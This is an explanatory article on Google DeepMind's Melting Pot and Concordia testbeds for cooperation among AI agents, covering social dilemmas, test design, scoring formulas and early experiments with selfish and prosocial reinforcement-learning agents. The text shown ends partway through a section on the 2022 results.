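# Melting Pot and Concordia: Google DeepMind's tests of cooperation and social simulation among AI agents

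## Cooperation problems among artificial agents

Melting Pot and Concordia are software testbeds for studying how artificial agents treat one another. In Melting Pot, groups of simulated agents move around small two-dimensional game worlds, where they pick apples, clean a river or fight over territory. Researchers measure how well the agents do when they play with agents they have never met. Agents in Concordia interact through language. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, chooses what each agent says and tries to do, and a special agent called the game master decides what happens as a result, like the storyteller in Dungeons & Dragons.

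Both testbeds come from the group around Joel Leibo at DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot with over 80 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250 tests in over 50 game worlds. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) released the code for Concordia in December 2023 and described it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Outside researchers could then compete on each testbed at NeurIPS, a large yearly machine-learning conference, in the *Melting Pot Contest 2023* and the *Concordia Contest 2024*. Both contests belonged to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on cooperation among AI systems. Google DeepMind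 co-sponsored them and supplied several of the organisers.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) had made the case for such research shortly before, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. People face cooperation problems everywhere, from driving on a busy road to preparing for a pandemic, and machines will take part in more and more of them. Much cooperation also rests on norms and precedents set early, so a bad pattern among the first deployed systems could be hard to undo. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish this problem from alignment, the problem of making a machine want what its user intends. Two software assistants might each serve their own user faithfully and still miss a deal that would have suited both users.

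### Social dilemmas

Many situations in the two testbeds are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. In the best-known case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means seeking their own gain at the other's expense. The payoffs below come from the version Agapiou and colleagues built into Melting Pot. The first number in each cell goes to the player named on the left.

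| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

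*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines social dilemmas in general using four payoffs: $R$ (the reward when both cooperate, here 3), $P$ (the punishment when both defect, 1), $S$ (the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector, 0) and $T$ (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, 5). A game is a social dilemma when $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and either $T > R$ or $P > S$, or both. The paper calls $T > R$ greed, since exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating with one, and $P > S$ fear, since defecting is better than cooperating alone.

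In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can defect out of greed or fear, while Stag Hunt and Chicken each involve only one of these motives. In the 2017 paper's Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. In Chicken, the only motive is greed, because the worst outcome comes when both defect. The condition $2R > T + S$ rules out games in which players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Melting Pot's version of Chicken breaks this condition. Two cooperators get 3 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 2, so players who take turns defecting average 3.5 each.

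With more than two players, the same tension takes two common forms. One is the public good, something that benefits everybody but that somebody has to provide. In Clean Up, a seven-player Melting Pot game, players earn a point for each apple they pick in an orchard. Pollution steadily builds up in a nearby river, which slows the apples' growth and, past a certain level, stops it. Players can clean the river, but only from close by, so whoever cleans has to leave the apples to the others. Each player would rather pick apples while someone else cleans, which economists call free-riding.

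The other form is a shared resource that overuse destroys. In Commons Harvest, an eaten apple has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each time step if three or more apples remain nearby, 0.5% if two remain, 0.1% if one remains, and no chance if none do. A player alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the game, but a player among others does, because someone else may take it first. In one variant of the map, the apples grow in rooms that a single player can guard, which splits the difficult group problem into several easy individual ones.

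### Mixed motives, competition and teamwork

Social dilemmas are a type of mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues place these games between pure conflict, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess or Go, and pure common interest, where all the players gain together, as in the team cooking video game Overcooked. Mixed-motive games are by far the largest group. Classified by how the players rank the four outcomes, there are 144 different two-player games with two choices each, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually creates an opportunity to cooperate too, even if only for two players against the third.

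AI research had nonetheless given a lot of attention to pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations, using keywords to roughly identify each paper's subject. Around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent work that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers cited dealt with conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other papers on multi-agent systems.

Two-player zero-sum games, where one side's winnings equal the other's losses, are attractive partly because a player can compute a strategy with a guaranteed worst case against any opponent. Mixed-motive games generally have no solution this convenient. The best way to act depends on what the other players are like, and trust, deception and commitment become important. Melting Pot includes purely competitive and purely cooperative games, but a clear majority of its tests have mixed motives.

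### Learners and language-model agents

Melting Pot's agents use reinforcement learning. An agent starts out acting more or less at random, receives a numerical reward when something good happens, and over millions of steps shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. It ends up with a policy, a rule that determines its next action from what it observes.

In a 2017 paper, Leibo and colleagues studied a game called Gathering, in which two agents collected apples and could fire a beam at each other. Two hits removed a player for a while, but firing earned no reward. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often where apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful. They also found that the payoffs in Gathering and in a second game, a wolf hunt, both reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma table, although changes that encouraged cooperation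 in one game discouraged it in the other. This difference is a good reason to study dilemmas in game worlds that unfold over time as well as in tables.

Researchers often train such agents by self-play, in which each agent learns only against copies of itself or agents that train alongside it. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned this way.

Concordia's agents use a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, including much about manners, bargaining and promises. The code around the model, called a scaffold, stores the agent's memories, assembles a prompt from them and passes on the model's reply as the agent's action. Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that their agents are not reinforcement learners, so no reward shapes their behaviour during a simulation.

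### Why success in training proves little

When agents train together, the problem each one is solving depends on how the others behave. If the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table runs for fifty rounds, an agent that always defects scores 250 points against a partner who always cooperates, while an agent that always cooperates scores 150. Against a partner who cooperates until the other side first defects, and then defects for the rest of the game, constant defection scores only 54, while constant cooperation still scores 150. Melting Pot contains both kinds of partner. An agent trained only with unconditional cooperators would have learned to defect, which would score badly against the second kind, and nobody could have seen this weakness from its training score.

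Agapiou and colleagues call this overfitting, the machine learning term for when a program fits itself to the peculiarities of its training examples. Researchers who build image classifiers guard against it by testing on pictures kept out of training. When Leibo and colleagues introduced Melting Pot in 2021, research on groups of learning agents had no widely accepted test of that kind.

Agents can overfit to their training partners even when their interests do not conflict. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) traces this to arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together. Driving on the left, for example, works as well as driving on the right until a driver arrives from a place with the other rule. According to *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), self-play avoids this problem in competitive games because each agent earns reward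 by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, which keeps creating new situations. Cooperative games lack that pressure, and training often settles on one brittle routine.

One can measure the damage. Train several pairs of agents separately, let every agent play with every other, and enter the scores in a square table. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which agents reach with their own training partners, and the remaining cells hold the cross-play scores, which they reach with strangers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the usual yardstick as the difference between the two averages,

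$$\overline{SP} - \overline{XP},$$

where a large gap points to conventions that arose by accident in training. The experiments in *OvercookedV2* (2025) show how large it can get. On one kitchen map with a counter in the middle, agents trained by self-play averaged a reward of 163 with their own partners. With partners from other training runs, some pairs kept up that level, many scored low and some failed completely. On other maps the same kind of agent cooperated well with strangers, apparently because there were few good ways to do the job and so few surprises.

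Agents often, but not always, do poorly with unfamiliar partners. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier findings that agents went from winning every game with familiar teammates to winning none with new ones. In its own experiments, however, agents that learned independently, without special training for new partners, coped with unfamiliar teammates about as well as agents from a more elaborate scheme that rotated their partners. These experiments cover only one domain, a team game. In a mixed-motive game, a stranger may also try to exploit the agent, so I would not assume the result holds there without a test.

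People who write scaffolds for language-model agents can overfit the agents to familiar situations and partners by tuning the prompts, even though the agents do not normally train against one another. For this reason, the organisers of the Concordia contest held back some situations until the final evaluation.

Leibo and colleagues explain what they want from a test with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and the share could change overnight if a competitor recalled its cars. The cars have to drive well in either case, including among drivers they never met in training. Their way of driving also has to work if every car adopts it. A car that always waits for a gap may only be slow among human drivers, but a junction full of such cars may never clear. Part of this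 problem had already appeared by 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues mentioned self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers who inched forward at intersections.

### Cooperative intelligence

Both contests set out to measure cooperative intelligence, which the Cooperative AI Foundation defines informally as an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many different environments and partners. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the report on the second contest, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) derive their version from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that when other agents are present, the range has to cover co-players as well.

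The informal definition combines reaching a goal with taking up chances for mutual gain, but an agent can do the first without the second. In the fifty-round example, the agent that exploits an unconditional cooperator reaches its goal very well and leaves its partner with nothing. Smith and colleagues therefore try to use only situations in which an agent does well if, and only if, it takes up the chances for mutual gain. A high score is evidence of cooperation only to the extent that they have succeeded in choosing such situations.

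Skill at cooperation does not always benefit everyone. Dafoe and colleagues warn that a group can use it to exclude others, and that some of the abilities behind it are similar to those needed for coercion. For example, an agent that can make credible promises can probably make credible threats too.

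## How a Melting Pot test is built and scored

Melting Pot separates training from testing. Researchers train a group of agents for as long as they like in one game world, whose map, objects and rules Leibo and colleagues call the substrate. They then stop all learning and put some of the agents, the focal population, into the same substrate with bots they have never met, the background population. They record how much reward the focal population collects. A substrate, a background population and a fixed mix of focal and background players make up a scenario, which is a single test.

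### Training on the substrate

Formally, a substrate is a partially observed Markov game for $N$ players. At each time step, each player sees only part of the game's state. The players all choose actions at the same time, each receives its own reward (often zero), and the state changes. The change may be random, but the probabilities of each outcome depend only on the current state and the actions just taken.

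In most substrates, a player sees an 88 by 88 pixel image covering nine rows of squares ahead of it, one row behind and five columns on either side. It isn't told the rules and has to learn by playing, for example, that apples bring reward or that they stop growing when the river is dirty. Its policy can draw on everything it has seen and done so far in the episode (one run of the game, usually 1,000 steps), so it can respond to its co-players during a test even though its neural network no longer changes.

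Training has almost no restrictions. Researchers can make agents share their rewards, or let them see what their co-players see. Agents that rely on this extra information will do badly in the tests, where they no longer have it. The kitchen substrates have an optional extra reward that makes cooperation much easier to discover, and Agapiou and colleagues remind users to switch it off before testing.

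Researchers may train their agents in any way except against the background population. The agents already know the substrate, so a poor test result points to trouble with the co-players rather than with an unfamiliar map. Melting Pot's code is public, though, so outside a contest only the researchers' honesty keeps the background population out of training.

### The focal per-capita return

The main measure is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal players in an episode:

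$$\bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{c}, g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N \mid \mathcal{M})\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the substrate, $f$ the focal population and $g$ the background population. The list $\mathbf{c} = (c_1,\dots,c_N)$ has a 1 for each focal player and a 0 for each bot, and $m$ is the number of focal players. The testers draw player $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ at random from $f$ if $c_i = 1$ and from $g$ if $c_i = 0$. $R_i$ is player $i$'s total reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random draws and episodes. Multiplying by $c_i$ leaves the bots' rewards out of the sum.

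Suppose three focal agents and four bots play Clean Up, the game with the orchard and the polluted river. The focal agents pick 120, 90 and 60 apples, and the bots pick 10, 10, 5 and none. The focal per-capita return is $(120+90+60)/3 = 90$, because the bots' apples don't count.

Agapiou and colleagues rejected the total reward of all players as the main measure, though it might seem a more natural way to measure cooperation. Melting Pot includes zero-sum games, where that total is always zero. The drawback of their choice is that a good score in a mixed-motive game isn't always a sign of cooperation. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, for example, a single focal agent joins seven bots that always cooperate, and it earns the most by exploiting them.

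### Resident, visitor and universalization modes

In resident mode the focal agents outnumber the bots. These scenarios usually test whether the cooperation that the agents developed among themselves continues when a few outsiders join. In one Clean Up scenario, four focal agents play with three bots that eat apples and never clean. According to Agapiou and colleagues, a good solution is for all four to clean at the same time. The apples then grow too fast for the free riders to eat them all before the cleaners return to the orchard.

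In visitor mode the bots are the majority, and the focal agents usually have to recognise an existing custom and adapt to it. Three focal agents might join four bots that clean almost constantly and rarely eat, and should then pick apples. In another scenario, the four bots alternate, eating for the first 200 steps and cleaning for the next 200. An agent that permanently stops cooperating once others seem to free-ride would misjudge these bots at the start and miss the chance to alternate with them, cleaning while they eat and eating while they clean.

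Some scenarios have equal numbers of focal agents and bots. One is an eight-player version of rock, paper, scissors in which players first collect objects that commit them to a choice. Four of the players are bots that always collect rock, so the focal agents should collect paper, seek out the bots and avoid one another.

The 2021 version also has a universalization mode, which uses no bots. Testers draw one policy from the focal population and give it to all $N$ players to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way. Because this mode needs no background population, researchers could easily include it in training, and Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose failures rather than to test generalization.

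### Division of labour

The way the testers draw focal agents has a large effect on which groups do well. Suppose seven agents learn Clean Up together and settle into a routine in which two always clean and five always eat. In training each of the seven takes one place, so the river always has its two cleaners. In a test, the testers fill every focal place by a separate random draw, and the same agent can come up more than once. With four focal places, the chance of drawing no cleaner is

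$$\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^4 \approx 0.26.$$

If the other three players are free-riding bots, nobody cleans the river in about a quarter of the episodes. The universalization test is even harsher, because five times in seven all seven players are eaters, and otherwise all seven are cleaners who pick hardly any apples.

Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty because they want generalists that divide the work during the episode by watching what others are doing, and groups with enough redundancy to cope with losing a member. This suits the car manufacturer in their example, which cannot choose which of its cars will meet at a junction. But Melting Pot would probably underrate a team of specialised programs that a company always deploys together.

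### Roles

Agapiou and colleagues added roles to version 2.0 for games in which the players differ from the start. A player's role determines what it can see and do, and can also determine its preferences. Researchers get a substrate factory instead of a fixed game. This function takes a list of roles and returns the matching game. Researchers can train with any list, but they don't know which one a test will use.

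When a game has different roles, the focal population must supply a policy for each one, and the testers fill each place only with agents trained for that role. This allows agents to specialize. The testers still choose at random among the agents trained for a role, so two agents with the same role cannot rely on a private arrangement about who does what.

The protocol for version 2.0 defines only resident and visitor modes. Agents that do badly with copies of themselves still score lower, because one agent can fill several focal places in the same test.

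### How the testers make the bots

Building a new test world takes about as much work as making a small computer game, and Leibo and colleagues saw this effort as the main obstacle to testing reinforcement-learning agents on unfamiliar problems. They reuse each world with different inhabitants, so each new background population creates a new test on the same map. Reinforcement learning automates much of the work of producing these populations.

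A designer chooses a behaviour, such as never attacking or attacking obsessively, and looks for a reward that will produce it. The substrate records events like eating an apple or hitting another player with a beam, and the designer can attach a reward to any of them. In the 2021 version of Capture the Flag, the bots earned 1 for hitting an opponent, 2 for hitting the opponent carrying the flag, 3 for returning their own team's dropped flag, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. These rewards make learning much easier for the bots than for the focal agents, which have only the picture and the game's own reward.

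The designer does not fully control what the bots learn. King of the Hill is a team game about holding the middle of the map. In one version of training, bots earned reward only for knocking out an opponent while their own team held the hill. Some learned to wait where knocked-out opponents re-enter the game. The best response is to run past them to the hill, which forces them to abandon the ambush. Playing against these bots became a separate test.

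Bots can overfit to their training partners just as focal agents can, and a bot whose behavior breaks down around unfamiliar agents is useless as a test. The developers therefore train the bots alongside others that are likely to behave like the agents they will meet. For the rock, paper, scissors game, they trained specialists in each of the three choices together with "free" bots that pursued the game's ordinary reward.

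Sometimes no single reward produces the right behaviour. For these cases the developers build a bot they call a puppet. They train one neural network to pursue many different goals, each tied to an event in the game, by switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for following the current one. A short program written by hand then chooses the goals, with rules of the form "if this happens, start doing that". Given a goal $G$ and an observation $x$, the puppet picks action $a$ with probability

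$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z\big(e(G)\big)\,\pi_z(a \mid x).$$

The network contains several component policies $\pi_z$, which it mixes using weights $\alpha_z$ that add up to one. It computes these weights from $e(G)$, a list of numbers that represents the goal, so changing the goal changes the mixture and therefore the bot's behaviour.

In one Clean Up scenario from 2021, six focal agents play with a puppet bot that cleans only when at least two other players are cleaning. Two cleaners at a time are usually the most efficient number, but once two focal agents start, the bot joins them and makes three. If one of the focal agents notices the surplus and goes back to the apples, the bot leaves too, and the remaining cleaner cannot keep the river clean enough. The focal agents do better if they accept having three cleaners.

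The developers also wanted tests for abilities that nobody could yet train. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two players have to guard the two entrances of a room and harvest its apples sparingly, which requires each to trust the other. Learning agents rarely managed this, so the developers placed a line of invisible tiles down the middle of each room and penalized the bots for crossing it during training. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall, so they guard their own entrance and leave the other half of the apples alone, as trustworthy partners would.

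Before accepting a bot, the developers run it for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, some familiar to it and some not, and reject it if it does not do what they trained it to do. This check is fairly light, because the focal agents in a later test may behave in ways that none of these bots did, and a bot described as a cooperator may not cooperate with them.

The bots also do not learn during a test, so the scores do not measure how a population would adapt to the newcomers over weeks or months. No person controls any of the bots, although the project's code page, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, includes scripts that let people play the substrates at a keyboard.

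### A worked example: Allelopathic Harvest

In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent can benefit from adopting a custom it dislikes. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) designed the game with 24 players and five colours of berry in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. Melting Pot's version has 16 players and three colours, red, green and blue. In version 2.0, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green by default. A player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other.

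The map has 348 berry plants, 116 of each colour at the start, all unripe. Players can eat only ripe berries, and an eaten berry becomes unripe again. They can also use a planting beam to change an unripe berry to another colour. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability

$$p = 0.000005 \times b,$$

where $b$ is the number of berries of that colour on the whole map. The more berries share a colour, the faster each of them ripens.

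This calculation assumes that players eat every berry as soon as it ripens, so all 348 are always unripe. With 116 of each colour, $p = 0.00058$, and $348 \times 0.00058 \approx 0.2$ berries ripen per step. If all 348 are the same colour, $p = 0.00174$, and about 0.6 ripen per step, which triples the harvest. Over an episode of 2,000 steps, the sixteen players have about 1,211 berries to share instead of 404, or 76 each instead of 25.

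A player scores more when all the berries are one colour, even if it prefers another. If the players share the berries equally, one that prefers red gets about 34 points on the mixed map, 76 on an all-green map and 151 on an all-red map.

Getting there is hard because the benefit is tiny at first. Changing one red plant to green on the mixed map adds

$$0.000005 \times \big[(117^2 - 116^2) - (116^2 - 115^2)\big] = 0.00001$$

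berries per step, which is 0.02 berries over the whole episode, for all sixteen players together. Planting pays off much better once one colour dominates. With 300 green plants and 24 of each other colour, one more green plant adds about 2.8 berries over the next 1,000 steps. The player that planted it gets only a sixteenth of them, though, and would rather eat while others plant. Köster and colleagues call these the start-up problem and the free-rider problem. In their simulations, the agents learned to overcome both and established common colours, sometimes against their own taste.

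Their agents settled on a colour while learning together. In Melting Pot's visitor scenario, the custom already exists and the visitors cannot learn anything new. Four agents that prefer red join twelve bots that the developers selected for their strong tendency to plant green. A player's figure takes on the colour it last planted, so the visitors can tell what the others are doing. They can go along with green or keep planting red.

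Suppose the visitors manage to keep $r$ plants red while the other $g = 348 - r$ are green, and all players eat equal shares of both. Each visitor then expects

$$\frac{2000}{16} \times 0.000005 \times (2r^2 + g^2)$$

points in an episode. The squares appear because the number of plants of a colour determines both how many berries can ripen and how fast each one does.

| Red plants | Green plants | Berries per player | Points per visitor |
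|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 348 | 76 | 76 |
| 87 | 261 | 47 | 52 |
| 174 | 174 | 38 | 57 |
| 232 | 116 | 42 | 76 |
| 348 | 0 | 76 | 151 |

If the four visitors keep a quarter of the map red, in proportion to their number, each gets about a third less than if they all planted green too. Planting red gives them a higher reward than an all-green map only if the number of red plants, $r$, satisfies $2r^2 + (348 - r)^2 > 348^2$, which means $r > 232$, or more than two thirds of the plants. Four players are unlikely to keep that many plants red while the other twelve keep planting green.

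The equal shares are a simplification. In the 2021 tests, agents trained specifically for this scenario averaged 161.2 points per visitor, about twice an equal share of an all-green harvest, presumably because they ate while the bots planted. The two-thirds threshold stays the same however much the visitors eat, as long as they eat the same fraction of the red berries as of the green ones.

It changes if they can keep the red berries to themselves. If they got all of the red berries and an equal share of the green ones, 78 red plants would be enough to make resistance worthwhile. But they would have to guard a large patch on an open map from twelve players who also like red berries, though not as much. I still think this is the weakest point in the case for conforming.

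### From returns to scores

A return of 76 would be a modest result in one scenario and an impossible one in another, so the developers convert returns to a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{R} - \bar{R}_{\min}}{\bar{R}_{\max} - \bar{R}_{\min}}.$$

$\bar{R}$ is the focal per-capita return of the agents under test, and $\bar{R}_{\min}$ and $\bar{R}_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns that any agent reached in the same scenario. The lowest usually comes from an agent that acts at random. The highest usually comes from an exploiter, an agent that trains for up to a billion steps in the test scenario itself, against bots that the other agents first meet during the test.

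In the 2021 version of the scenario with the green-planting bots, the random agent averaged −1.5 points and the exploiter 161.2. Agents that averaged 80 points would score

$$\frac{80 + 1.5}{161.2 + 1.5} \approx 0.50,$$

roughly half of what a selfish learner could achieve with a great deal of practice on this exact test.

Other agents can outscore the exploiter. It learns only from its own reward, so it can fail in games that reward restraint, and in some scenarios it does no better than the random agent. Scores can therefore exceed 1 when researchers fix the top of the scale at the exploiter's return. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) does this in Commons Harvest: Open, where apples grow back only if players leave enough of them. The best of ten agents trained with the method it proposes averaged 1.63. Under the developers' own rule, the best agent always gets 1, so adding a stronger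 agent can lower the other agents' scores even if they play the same way as before.

### Effects on the other players

The focal per-capita return leaves out the background bots' rewards. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the bots' average return, as a rough indication of how the agents might affect people. In the berry example, visitors who kept 87 plants red would cut their own reward from 76 to 52 points and the reward of each bot that prefers green from 151 to 90. The main score would include only the visitors' loss. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the leading entries' focal and background returns, and uses the comparison to argue for using other measures alongside the mean focal return.

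A second measure describes how evenly the background players' rewards are spread. It is one minus the Gini coefficient, a common index of income inequality:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left|R_i^+ - R_j^+\right|}{2k\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i^+}$$

Here $k$ is the number of background players, and $R_i^+$ is player $i$'s return, or zero if the return is negative. If four background players earn 30, 10, 0 and 0 points, the differences over all ordered pairs add up to 200, and $Q = 1 - 200/320 = 0.375$. Equal returns give 1. Leibo and colleagues say $Q$ is 0 when a single player gets everything, but their formula gives $1/k$ in that case, which is 0.25 for four players. Because the formula turns negative returns into zeros, it also treats a player that earned nothing the same as one whose return fell far below zero because the focal agents attacked it.

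Neither measure covers fairness among the focal agents. In Commons Harvest: Closed, a few players can occupy the rooms where the apples grow and keep everyone else out. Agapiou and colleagues point out that agents could take turns instead and harvest just as much with far less inequality, but they had never seen agents learn to do this on their own. Taking turns would not raise the focal per-capita return, since the average is the same however the apples are divided.

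## The developers' own experiments with Melting Pot

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and Leibo and colleagues used it to test three reinforcement-learning algorithms. For each algorithm and substrate, they trained one group of agents, with as many agents as the game has players. Each agent trained with the others for a billion steps before the tests.

A3C was a well-established general-purpose algorithm. V-MPO was newer and among the best on single-agent tasks. OPRE was the only one designed for games with several players. During training, its critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, also receives the other players' observations. Leibo and colleagues used the settings from the paper that introduced each algorithm, without tuning them.

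They also trained a prosocial version of each algorithm. An ordinary, "selfish" agent learns from its own reward, while a prosocial agent gets an equal share of everybody's reward at each step:

$$\tilde{r}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

If one of the seven players in Clean Up leaves the orchard to clean the river, and the others pick seven more apples as a result, a selfish cleaner gains nothing and a prosocial one gains a point.

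V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, and V-MPO's lead came from competitive games. In King of the Hill, V-MPO agents averaged −3 points against one team of bots, which is close to a draw. A3C agents averaged −970, so the bots must have held the hill for almost all of the 1,000 steps. In the two Collaborative Cooking games, where players prepare and deliver food together, every kind of agent finished training with a score of zero.

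### Prosocial agents among strangers

Overall, the prosocial agents did worse in the tests than the selfish ones, sometimes in games where they had done just as well in training. Leibo and colleagues give two examples, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky.

In Melting Pot's Stag Hunt, eight players collect stag and hare tokens, and two players compare tokens when one hits the other with a beam. Two stag hunters get 4 points each, a hare hunter always gets 2, and a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets nothing. Mixed collections count in proportion, so a player with three stag tokens and one hare token gets $0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ points from a pure hare hunter. The player with the smaller reward then leaves the game for 200 steps, a fifth of the episode.

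Bach or Stravinsky works the same way, but the players want to match. If both choose Bach, one gets 3 points and the other gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the scores are swapped. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

The table shows the average points per focal player in 2021.

| Situation | A3C, selfish | A3C, prosocial | OPRE, selfish | OPRE, prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
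| Stag Hunt, training | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, training | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, visiting Bach players | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, visiting Stravinsky players | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Leibo and colleagues explain the drop as overfitting. Prosocial agents learn only cooperative strategies, because everyone they train with cooperates, and defectors can then exploit them in the tests. This explanation fits the second row well, where a prosocial OPRE agent among hare hunters averaged 2.4 points, not much more than the 1.3 of an agent that acts at random.

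Naivety about defectors explains the rest of the table less well. Nobody defects in a group of stag hunters, yet the prosocial visitors still earned much less than the selfish ones. Perhaps the seven bots took most of the stag tokens and left too few for a visitor that had learned only to hunt stag. The bots in Bach or Stravinsky don't exploit anybody either. They stick to one composer, and a visitor does best by going along with them. The prosocial agents probably struggled because they had little practice with anyone, defector or not, who behaved differently from their training partners.

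Some tests also reward exploitation, which lowers prosocial agents' scores however well they cope with strangers. In the 2021 version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator earns 4 points. When placed with seven bots that always cooperate, a selfish A3C agent averaged 30.9 points and a prosocial one averaged 5.7.

The gap was even larger with seven bots that cooperate until their partners have defected on them twice and then defect for the rest of the game. Leibo and colleagues expected a visitor to do best by cooperating until near the end. Selfish A3C agents averaged 52.3 with these bots, against 8.7 for prosocial ones. A visitor that defects twice on each bot collects $7 \times 2 \times 4 = 56$ points, so the bots' tolerance for two defections probably made exploiting them worthwhile.

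### Clean Up and the commons

The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the river. Players can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 50 steps, and a group could use this to punish free riders. The table shows the average number of apples per focal player in 2021.

| Situation | A3C, selfish | A3C, prosocial | OPRE, selfish | OPRE, prosocial | V-MPO, selfish | V-MPO, prosocial |
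|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Four focal agents with three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Three focal agents with four bots that mostly clean | 91.5 | 380.3 | 330.6 | 290.7 | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Seven copies of one agent | 0.0 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 13.5 |

Selfish agents never learned to keep the river clean, so they harvested practically nothing on their own. They did well only when bots cleaned for them. According to Leibo and colleagues, only the prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than random.

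The prosocial agents' learned behavior was fragile, though. The V-MPO group picked 188.6 apples each in training, but only 28.4 when three of the seven players were free riders, and 13.5 when all seven were copies of the same agent. The drop to 13.5 is what one would expect if some agents had learned only to clean and others only to eat.

Sharing rewards also helped in Commons Harvest: Open, where apples grow back only near other apples. Selfish agents finished training with about 16 apples each. Agents that move at random got 30, because they collected apples too inefficiently to strip the map. Prosocial agents got between 51 and 66. Their advantage shrank when two of the sixteen players were bots that harvest greedily, and disappeared with six, because the bots ate the apples that the prosocial agents left. The prosocial agents then averaged 5.5 to 13.4 apples, while the selfish ones still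 got about 16.

Sharing rewards also makes learning harder. An agent rewarded whenever anyone does something useful cannot easily tell which of its own actions helped, and it may learn to do nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. In one of the chemistry games, where players carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions running, selfish OPRE agents averaged 237.9 points in training and prosocial ones averaged 5.1. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a successful agent would need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

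### What the bots gained

Leibo and colleagues also measured how the bots fared. They left out zero-sum games and scenarios with a majority of focal agents, which have few bots to measure. On average, the bots earned more when they played with prosocial agents. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned their part and were poor partners.

Inequality usually did not rise. In Chicken, however, the bots' average return rose sharply and inequality among them rose slightly, probably because only some of them found a prosocial player to exploit.

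The bots' gain came partly at the expense of the prosocial agents, which lowered those agents' scores. When a bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects on a cooperating visitor, the bot gets 4 points and the visitor none. The main score counts only the visitor's loss. A developer who cares about how a product affects the people around it might therefore prefer the agents that ranked lower, at least where the other players are not simply taking advantage of them.

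### A larger suite and a different ranking

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 on more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. They trained each algorithm three times on every substrate and averaged the results. They also renamed A3C to ACB (Actor-Critic Baseline), since by then it differed a lot from the original A3C.

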